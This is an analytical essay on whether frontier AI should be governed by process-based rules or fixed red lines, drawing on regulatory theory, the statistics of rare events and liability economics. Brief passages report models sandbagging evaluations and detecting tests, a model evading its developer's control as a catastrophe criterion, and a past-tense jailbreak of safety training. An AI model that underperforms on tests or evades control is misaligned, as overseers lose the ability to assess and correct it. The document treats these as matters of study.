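# Rare catastrophes and regulator knowledge gaps as reasons for process-based AI rules

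## The argument, the counterargument and the kinds of rule they concern

Process-based rules for artificial intelligence require the companies that build the most advanced AI systems to analyse their products' risks, plan how to address them, follow the plan and keep records. The rules do not define a safe system. Academic writers call this approach management-based regulation. US agencies adopted it for chemical plants in 1992 and for meat and poultry processing in 1996, and California applied it to AI developers in September 2025 with a statute, SB 53. By August 2026, three US states had enacted laws built around safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). These frameworks are documents in which developers set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

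Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether process-based rules are the right kind of law for AI. Supporters hold that governments cannot yet say what a safe system is, and so must require developers to work it out. Critics accept nearly the same facts but conclude that governments should set fixed limits that apply regardless of a developer's own analysis.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

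*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems in existence. A system that meets this definition this year will probably stop meeting it as the technology advances. Building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms doing so at five to ten.

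The text of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This count is a rough stand-in for capability, used because a statute needs something easier to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the same threshold in an earlier California bill, SB 1047. SB 53 makes some allowance for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

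The statute's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings estimates in *What is California's AI safety law* that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

"Catastrophic risk" has a specific legal meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

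- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. The dollar figure is a legislative choice, and SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set it at $500 million. The word "foreseeable" also matters because the case for process-based rules rests partly on hazards that nobody has yet foreseen.

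### Three stages at which a rule can intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of the rule types. It divides a firm's activity into three stages, planning, acting and output, and each type of rule intervenes at a different stage. Output includes side effects such as pollution or injury as well as the goods the firm sells.

A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and it prescribes or forbids a particular design, device or step. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on safety rules in hazardous industries, gives the example of a rule requiring a firm to put up a hazard warning sign in a set colour scheme. An inspector can check the sign at a glance, but the firm must use it even if it knows a better way to warn people.

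A performance-based rule targets a firm's output by setting a result to reach or avoid, and it lets the firm choose how. For example, a building code might require that everyone inside can get out within a stated time, and the architect could meet that requirement with wider stairs, more exits or a different floor plan. This kind of rule works only if someone can measure the result.

A process-based rule intervenes at the planning stage, and US food safety law includes an example. The law requires government inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which works poorly against microbes. The 1996 rules kept those inspections and also required each meat plant to trace its production from the moment the food arrives, identify the hazards at every stage, and find the points at which it can control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes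 down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Inspectors may review the plan and the records, but the plant does not need approval before it starts, and the government does not tell it which limits to choose.

Regulators often combine these types of rule. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, US pipeline regulators require a low-voltage current on steel pipe to stop external corrosion, a technology-based rule for a well-understood problem. They also set a performance-based rule, which caps operating pressure by a formula and lets the designer choose steel and wall thickness to suit. They require each operator to write its own damage-prevention programme against accidental strikes by diggers, where the danger depends on who lives and works near the pipe.

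Some professionals call process-based rules "performance-based" because both kinds leave room for choice, although a process-based rule requires no particular result. The National Academies also treat general duties and liability as a separate, fourth group, which includes the US requirement that employers keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. These rules address the final harm in broad terms and encourage firms to take care mainly through penalties after an accident.

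### Where bright-line limits fit

A bright-line limit is a fixed boundary set from outside the firm, and crossing it is a breach whatever the firm's own analysis concludes. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe such rules as taking two forms: they permit or prohibit courses of action, or they fix mandatory levels of performance. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the EU's prohibition of social scoring by governments restrict actions, while a ceiling on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions restricts a result. A bright line can therefore be technology-based or performance-based, and is not a fourth stage of intervention. It differs from a process-based rule because someone outside the firm sets the boundary, whereas the meat plant chose its own numerical limits.

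The same test applies to the thresholds that AI companies publish. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since issued frameworks naming capabilities that would trigger a pause or tighter security. Each company chose its own thresholds and can generally revise them, though they may look like bright lines.

In the AI debate, a red line is a bright-line limit meant to prevent catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The idea's best-known advocates run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose workshops have converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons.

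Governments and campaigners tend to have different bans in mind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that prohibitions there mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI. The international debate is largely about bans on what a model can do, which would require the developer to show, before release, that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. A capability is neither an action by the firm nor a harm that has happened. The closest match among older rules is the product safety test, which Coglianese and Lazer count as performance-based because passing it stands in for the absence of harm.

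### The Coglianese and Lazer grid

Coglianese and Lazer begin with cost to explain when a government should choose one type of rule over another. If a government could research, write, monitor and enforce rules at no cost, any of the three types would do. Since it cannot, the choice depends on what it can afford to find out, which they reduce to two questions.

The first question is whether the regulator can measure the output, or something closely tied to it, at reasonable cost. The measurement can be indirect. For example, an agency can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. The second question is whether the regulated firms are homogeneous, meaning that most of them operate in similar ways at any given time and their technology stays fairly stable. A sector is heterogeneous to the extent that it fails either condition.

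| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms dissimilar or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can measure the output | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Regulator cannot measure the output | Technology-based | Process-based |

In the bottom right cell, no single design suits every firm, so a technology-based rule will be wrong for many of them, and a performance-based rule fails because nobody can check the result. The government can still say what a competent plan must contain and hold firms to it. Coglianese and Lazer find a "strong theoretical justification" for process-based rules here, all other things being equal. But they warn that a firm usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm, yet has little reason to spend money doing so or to share what it knows. The rule's benefits stay theoretical if it cannot make firms take public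 goals seriously in their plans, a problem the same paper examines with a model of incentives.

Frontier AI does not fit that cell in quite the way meat plants do. The grid was designed for sectors of many dissimilar firms, where it is hard to write one rulebook for all of them. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and they copy one another quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, basically every other frontier company replicated the technique. Coglianese and Crum do call AI highly heterogeneous, but much of their evidence concerns AI as a whole, from self-driving cars to social media feeds, and the countless uses of a single general-purpose model. For frontier developers, the stronger reason to use the right-hand column is that the technology changes fast.

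The small number of firms may count both for and against process-based rules. Large companies can staff a risk-management system, whereas many small utilities asked for plain instructions when US regulators extended process-based rules to local gas distribution. But an agency that oversees eight companies can study each of them closely, which makes limits written for a particular developer more realistic than they would be for thousands of food plants.

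### The argument for process-based rules

Schuett and colleagues come close to stating the whole argument. They propose broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, which developers would satisfy by methods of their own under close supervision, and they list seven assumptions on which the proposal depends. Put in numbered steps, the argument for process-based rules runs:

1. The hazards of frontier AI are poorly understood, so a regulator cannot specify in advance which designs are safe or which results to forbid.
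2. Catastrophes are too rare to observe, so a regulator cannot measure safety by counting them or learn much from past cases.
3. Most of the expertise and information sits inside the developers.
4. A rule that fixes a design or a result needs a regulator that knows what to write down. A process-based rule needs a regulator that can judge whether a developer's analysis and plan are adequate, which is easier.
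5. Therefore the law should regulate the developer's process.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues state the first two premises most sharply in *Dark Speculation* (2025). A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what liver damage is and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot list all the events whose probabilities they would estimate, and many of those events have never happened. Schuett and colleagues support the third premise by citing developers' unrestricted access to their own models and the salaries those companies can pay. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, also says that developers are better placed to assess their systems than the businesses that build on them.

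### The counterargument

The case against takes the same facts and draws different consequences from them:

1. The hazards are poorly understood by developers as well, so a developer's own analysis may miss the one that matters.
2. Catastrophes are too rare to observe, so years without one do not show that a developer's process works.
3. The expertise sits inside companies whose interests differ from the public's, so a regulator will struggle to tell a sound process from a well-written one.
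4. A process-based rule therefore relies on a judgement that the regulator is badly placed to make. A bright-line limit needs only a regulator that can see whether a developer has crossed it.
5. Therefore the law should set fixed limits from outside.

Some of the support comes from writers who do not share the conclusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on whether safety controls work "severely limited". The National Academies say one weakness of process-based rules is that agencies may lack the expertise to review each firm's plan. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives depart from the public interest, but are unsure whether this is a reason to prefer principles or detailed rules, because firms might abuse the freedom that principles give them or game detailed rules. A former frontier-lab researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on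 Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expressed the appeal of a fixed limit most clearly, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept the facts in the first three steps, but they disagree mainly about the fourth. Critics deny that judging a developer's process is easier than writing a limit, at least when the developer supplies most of the evidence. But Schuett and colleagues assert that assessing safety practices is significantly easier than specifying them. Defenders of process-based rules also deny that a regulator can readily see when a developer has crossed a useful limit. Coglianese and Crum argue that the harmful outputs of AI are often too numerous, too hard to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor.

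Earlier steps in both arguments are open to smaller disputes. A critic can reject the strong form of the first premise, because regulators can be ignorant of most hazards and still know a few well enough to forbid them. A defender can respond to the critics' third step by arguing that private and public interests partly overlap. A food company, for example, would lose its customers if it made them ill.

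Few of these writers want only one type of rule. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted prescriptions where the remedy is obvious, such as making a chatbot give out a crisis line number when a user asks about self-harm. Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to grow more specific as knowledge improves. If their assumptions proved wrong, they write, a government might dictate permitted training procedures, list forbidden capabilities, or cap the computing power used to train a model. They say this approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could put them into words, if people outside the developers could innovate on safety about as well as the developers, and if legal certainty were a key aim. In 2024 they did not think frontier AI had reached that point.

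## Poorly understood hazards and the difficulty of specifying a safe outcome

How much the first premise does for process-based rules depends on what exactly regulators do not know about the hazards of frontier AI.

### Harm, cause and threshold

To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator needs to know what the harm would be, what leads to it, and how much of that is too much. For a poison in drinking water, scientists can often identify the illness, the substance and a maximum concentration. For frontier AI, the harm is usually easier to name than the model properties that lead to it or the level at which they become dangerous, and SB 53 already attaches figures to the harm.

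The first version of Anthropic's safety framework defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that such numbers lacked a rigorous justification and that a company could argue for a higher one to escape scrutiny. This is mostly a disagreement about values, and a legislature can settle it by choosing a number, but Kasirzadeh's other cases are harder. Several models that are each safe alone might cause a disaster together, or AI-powered misinformation might gradually erode trust in democratic institutions. In the misinformation case, a regulator would struggle even to say what event the rule should prevent.

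A legislature could easily write a performance-based rule forbidding developers to release a model that contributes to mass deaths, but nobody could detect a breach until people had died. To act earlier, the regulator needs a proxy for the harm that it can measure before release, such as the crash tests used for cars. It cannot choose a proxy without knowing which properties of a model are dangerous, and it cannot set the pass mark without knowing how much is too much. Regulators often know which harm they want to prevent, but not the causes and thresholds they would need to write a preventive performance-based rule.

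Everyone agrees on the harm from biological and chemical weapons, but where to set a threshold for AI models is much less settled. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.1 used two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company's theory is that scarce expertise holds attackers back, but somebody still has to decide how much help is meaningful.

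### Variety and change

Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed limits do not suit AI. They write that regulation works by generalising, so it depends on a fairly stable class of products that cause identifiable problems for reasonably well-understood reasons. AI systems differ in purpose, neural network design and training data, and changes to the training set-up can make their performance vary greatly. The harms differ too, and no single design standard or performance test would have caught these three. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the fatal collision but could not identify what she was. Social media algorithms recommended self-harm content to a 14-year-old girl in the months before her suicide. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men because most past applicants in its training data were men.

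Their example of a ban on racial variables shows how a rule can fail when a regulator mistakes the cause of a harm. If a government tries to prevent discrimination by forbidding developers to use race as an input, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race. The ban might even make discrimination worse by stopping developers from checking whether their models treat racial groups differently.

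Coglianese and Crum cite a database of more than 1,000 AI risks, but this evidence has limited bearing on catastrophe because it is so broad, while a statute like SB 53 is concerned with only a handful of risks. They also allow for fixed requirements, such as the crisis-line rule, alongside process-based ones, with the firm still using its own risk management to look for other risks. They add in a footnote that regulators could reasonably require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes.

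They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models because their uses vary so much. This seems right for safety in general but less convincing for particular catastrophic tasks. Helping someone make a nerve agent is a narrow task even for a general-purpose model, and a tester can check for that ability without listing everything else the model can do. It is harder to know whether the test measures the real danger and how long it will keep doing so.

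### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Even where a regulator could find the right limit, finding it might cost more than it saves. The standard economic treatment is Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow uses "rule" more narrowly than this account has so far, to mean a legal command whose content lawmakers work out before anyone acts, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour". A "standard" gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was unreasonable. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because each person must work out what the law requires, and then an adjudicator must do the same.

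It follows that frequency matters. In a simplified form, let F be the extra cost of writing the precise rule and s the saving each time someone applies it instead of a standard. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses, n, satisfies

n > F / s

In a hypothetical case where the rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $10,000 per use, it pays for itself after 1,000 uses. A speed limit would reach that number almost immediately. A rule applied once per model release would take 25 years if eight AI developers each released five models a year, and only the uses before the rule goes out of date count. Technical change makes that period short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

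But the result depends heavily on s, the amount a precise rule saves per release. Judging whether a frontier model is safe under a vague standard may take months of expert work by both the developer and the regulator. If a precise rule saved $1 million per release, ten releases would be enough to justify writing it. The small number of developers is therefore a weaker reason to prefer standards than it first appears.

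Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be complicated, with different tests for different kinds of model, and a standard can be simple. Applied to Coglianese and Crum's argument, this distinction makes the variety of AI a reason for more complicated law, which lawmakers could in principle write in advance, and its changeability a reason to fill in the content later.

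To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator would have to decide what a standard requires before release, by reviewing what each developer proposes, and developers could exploit this process. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that does not know firms' compliance costs. Under a standard, it can watch what firms do, infer their costs and then set a more suitable requirement. This approach looks best when costs are very uncertain and firms can adjust cheaply if they guess wrong. However, firms that are large relative to the market will act to influence the final standard, a problem that a rule fixed in advance avoids. Almost all frontier AI firms are large in this sense. A developer could, for example, hold back on a safeguard so that the regulator concludes it is impractical.

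### What developers could measure in 2025 and 2026

A performance-based rule for frontier AI would probably rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on set tasks. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, conclude that current methods don't reliably assess either what models can do or how they tend to behave. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can answer through shortcuts, so scores can overstate their abilities. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, some models have underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will. Because some scores are too high and others too low,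 a regulator cannot correct them by adding the same margin to each one.

A test that measures ability well may still predict harm poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In other work, researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

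Tests also become less useful as models improve. A developer can rule out a dangerous ability while its model fails the relevant tasks, but once the model passes nearly all of them, the score no longer shows how far its abilities extend. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and so posed very little risk of automating research. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their ceiling and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey may be a reasonable stopgap, but it would be a poor test to write into law.

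For weapons, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, points to the company's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such trials can be more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and expensive, and qualified participants are scarce. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of an earlier system card, reports that the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. This change is some evidence for the first premise, since a company with full access to its own models found sharp thresholds hard to maintain, but a company that preferred more discretion would be expected to make the same change.

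A performance-based rule requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, as well as a way to measure that risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts AI with two older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are proxies for risk and don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be.

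AI companies' risk thresholds are not comparable. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compiled, a "high" rating at OpenAI means a model needs safeguards and security controls, while at Meta it means the company will not release the model. Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines, including their own previous model or a competitor's. If every company compares its model with the latest one on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover errors in testing and later improvements in a model, but company frameworks often omit it. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

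Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the measure in SB 53, and it avoids most of these difficulties because a developer can measure it directly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the measure appealed to lawmakers because, for years, developers could roughly predict a model's performance from the computing power and data they put in, and only a few large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Reasoning models weakened the connection between training compute and performance because they gain ability by using more computing power when they answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

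Caputo also suspected that larger training runs were ceasing to improve models. That suspicion has held up less well, since Bengio and colleagues report that more compute in initial training still helps. Compute remains a tolerable way to decide which developers a law covers, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork or a missed company. It is much weaker as a limit on danger, as the case of o1-mini showed.

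### Seven assumptions, and the ignorance that developers share

These findings support the first premise fairly well, at least against a finely tuned performance-based rule, but they do not yet show who should decide instead. Schuett and colleagues are unusually explicit about what else the case for broad principles requires, labeling their assumptions A to G.

| | Assumption | What it concerns |
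|---|---|---|
| A | The risks are poorly understood and evolve rapidly | Ignorance |
| B | Many safety practices are at an early stage | Ignorance |
| C | Frontier developers are best placed to devise better practices | Ignorance, and who can reduce it |
| D | Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Incentives |
| E | Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Regulators |
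| F | Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Regulators |
| G | Developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires | Developers' resources |

Assumptions A and B are good reasons not to write today's methods into law. For example, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied for several years on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By 2024, some researchers had evidence that intervening directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A statute that prescribed the older method would have given developers little reason to look for the newer one. Schuett and colleagues still think lawmakers can already specify some things, such as the categories of information developers must report.

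But assumptions A and B describe what nobody knows, which leads to the main objection. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that it will avoid particular harmful ones. Researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. If developers know nearly as little as regulators, this lack of knowledge is no reason to leave the choice to developers. The argument for leaving it to them then has to rest on assumptions C, E and F, and D counts against those.

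Defenders of process-based rules can reply that developers need only know more than regulators, and they do. Developers know what data they used and what safety problems came up during training, they work with internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can study, and they can run experiments. Coglianese and Crum argue that a process-based rule is most valuable when harms are hard to specify, because it can force a firm to define them more clearly and to look for others. On this view, the law makes developers produce knowledge that nobody has yet. That is a good argument for requiring developers to investigate, but whether they should also decide what to do about the results is a separate question. A government can require the research and make that decision itself, and it can hire its own experts. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules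 that in-house specialists wrote.

A regulator that does not know the exact threshold can still set a limit that is probably too strict and accept the drawbacks. Kasirzadeh suggests something like this for the most capable systems, with lower thresholds, wider safety buffers, and a burden on the developer to show that a model is safe before deploying it or scaling it up. The drawbacks could be serious if the limit blocked useful systems that were never dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. The fact that a hazard is poorly understood is not enough to determine which error is worse.

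AI developers are better placed than anyone else to find out which properties of a model are dangerous, because that takes access to the model, computing power and skilled staff. But they have no comparable expertise in how much risk the public should bear. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers work out how to build an aircraft that stays within that limit.

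## What cannot be learned from catastrophes that almost never happen

If a government set an acceptable frequency for AI catastrophes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, someone would have to check whether developers met it. Counting catastrophes would tell them little, because the count for those of the size that SB 53 covers would probably be zero in most years, whether the rules were good or bad. Counting works for common harms. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote about meat plants, US health officials attributed about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year to unsafe food, so a large change in the yearly total would have been informative.

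### What a clean record can prove

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in one trial, where a trial is one developer operating for one year. If the trials are independent and p never changes, the probability that n of them pass without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke. That value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

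Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

According to the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule when a feared side effect never appears in a clinical trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. The true risk may be far lower, because this figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

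A regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show in the same way that the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per developer-year. With six frontier developers, that would take 500 years. Ten years without a catastrophe at the same six would rule out only risks above about 5% per developer per year, a rate at which the industry would have a catastrophe roughly every three years on average.

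Even these figures are optimistic, because neither assumption holds well for AI. Frontier developers copy one another's techniques, so six of them may share the same hidden flaw, and a year without a catastrophe at all six may then be little more evidence of safety than a year without one at a single developer. The systems also change quickly, so a safe year with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, which may have abilities the earlier models lacked.

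### Telling a safer regime from a more dangerous one

A regulator may not need to know the absolute risk. It may only want to know whether a new set of rules works better than the old one, which sounds easier. Suppose the yearly risk per firm is 1 in 100 under one regime and 1 in 200 under another, and ten firms operate for a decade, giving 100 firm-years. The chance of seeing no catastrophe at all is

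- 0.99^100, or about 37%, under the more dangerous regime;
- 0.995^100, or about 61%, under the safer one.

A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely under the safer rules. Someone who initially thought either set of rules equally likely to be in place would end that decade 62% confident that it was the safer set. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 60 years without a catastrophe at any of the ten firms, and even under the safer rules the chance of that is only about 5%.

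One catastrophe would be equally weak evidence. The probability of exactly one in 100 firm-years is about 37% under the dangerous regime and 30% under the safer one, so an observer who started at even odds would become only 55% confident that the regime was the dangerous one. Legislators would probably react more strongly. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies report from the Transportation Research Board, describes how a long period without disasters may persuade a regulator that ineffective rules work, and how a single disaster may persuade everyone that sound rules have failed.

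Offshore drilling is the report's main example. In spring 2010, President Obama said that technological advances had made it significantly safer. Weeks later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. A regulator can learn a good deal from such a catastrophe about how things go wrong, but almost nothing about how often they will. The investigations that followed were far more useful than one more accident in the statistics because they examined causes. They criticised US rules for concentrating on individual risk factors and neglecting how equipment and people interact.

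### Why more testing does not solve the problem

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The paper adds that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

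Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from early bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this improvement and found that the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs were gone, but that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

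Redundancy was another hope, but it depends on failures being independent, which is hard to achieve. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each errs independently once in a million runs, two will err together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more errors coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. An AI developer that multiplied together the failure rates of its refusal training, input filter and output filter would also be assuming independence, and a single well-disguised request might get past all three.

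Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. This could help with AI, since a developer can put millions of questions to a model before release, but the tests must resemble real use, and someone must judge whether each answer was safe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back over two decades of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but find that the results then depend on test equipment and judgments of correctness that may themselves be unreliable. That doubt is large for models that can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Random testing is also a poor guide to misuse, because attackers choose their inputs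 deliberately.

The earlier paper by the same pair bears more directly on process-based rules. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for a time t without failing. The probability that it will survive a further time s is

t / (t + s)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. Applied to AI, 100 quiet firm-years would justify only even odds on the next 100.

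Littlewood and Strigini also ask how far a good development process can make up for the missing data. If a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, an observer who starts from ignorance should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody could tell that the old ones had succeeded. For extremely reliable systems, the second assumption is in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good process by itself supports only modest claims about the product.

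They complained in 2011 that the profession had not recorded its results, so that after twenty years there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped. They do not think good practice is useless. Engineers using IEC 61508, a leading international standard for safety-related electronics, could not agree on what following it proved about a system. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still asked what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses supporting claims of tiny accident probabilities are so often wrong. Strigini does not attribute these errors to dishonesty. Under a process-based rule for AI, a regulator would have to rely on similar analyses for a technology with a much shorter history.

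### Why liability after the event does not fill the gap

Liability seems to offer a way round all this. If a developer must pay for the harm it causes, no official has to estimate the risk, because the company has every reason to estimate it and take suitable care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules:

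- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- how much each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, superior knowledge inside the companies favours liability. The ability to pay points strongly the other way. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why. Let x be a firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society wants the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h. The firm will instead minimise

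x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where y is everything the firm owns and q is the chance that its victims sue. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, making the harm larger no longer changes what the firm does. A company with $500 billion to lose would take the same care over a $1 trillion disaster as over a $10 trillion one.

The same logic applies to whether a project should go ahead at all. In Shavell (2005), a study of rules that make firms hold minimum assets or insurance, a party that would pay for all the harm it does acts only when its benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose an AI project is worth $10 billion, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the firm can pay at most $500 billion. The risk at which each should stop is

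- for society, $10 billion / $10 trillion = 0.1%;
- for the firm, $10 billion / $500 billion = 2%.

At a risk of 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the project's value, but the firm goes ahead because it expects to pay only $5 billion. If there were also only a 50% chance that anyone could trace the harm to the firm and sue, it would go ahead at any risk below 4%.

The example treats the project's value to the firm as its value to everyone, which is probably unfair to a company whose models help many people. But society's gain would have to reach $200 billion, twenty times the firm's, for the two stopping points to meet. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for moderate disasters, though hardly for one costing $10 trillion. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where the possible harm may exceed any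 industry's ability to compensate. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, however large the accident. Kierans and colleagues also find AI developers so opaque that establishing who is liable is hard, which in Shavell's terms lowers q.

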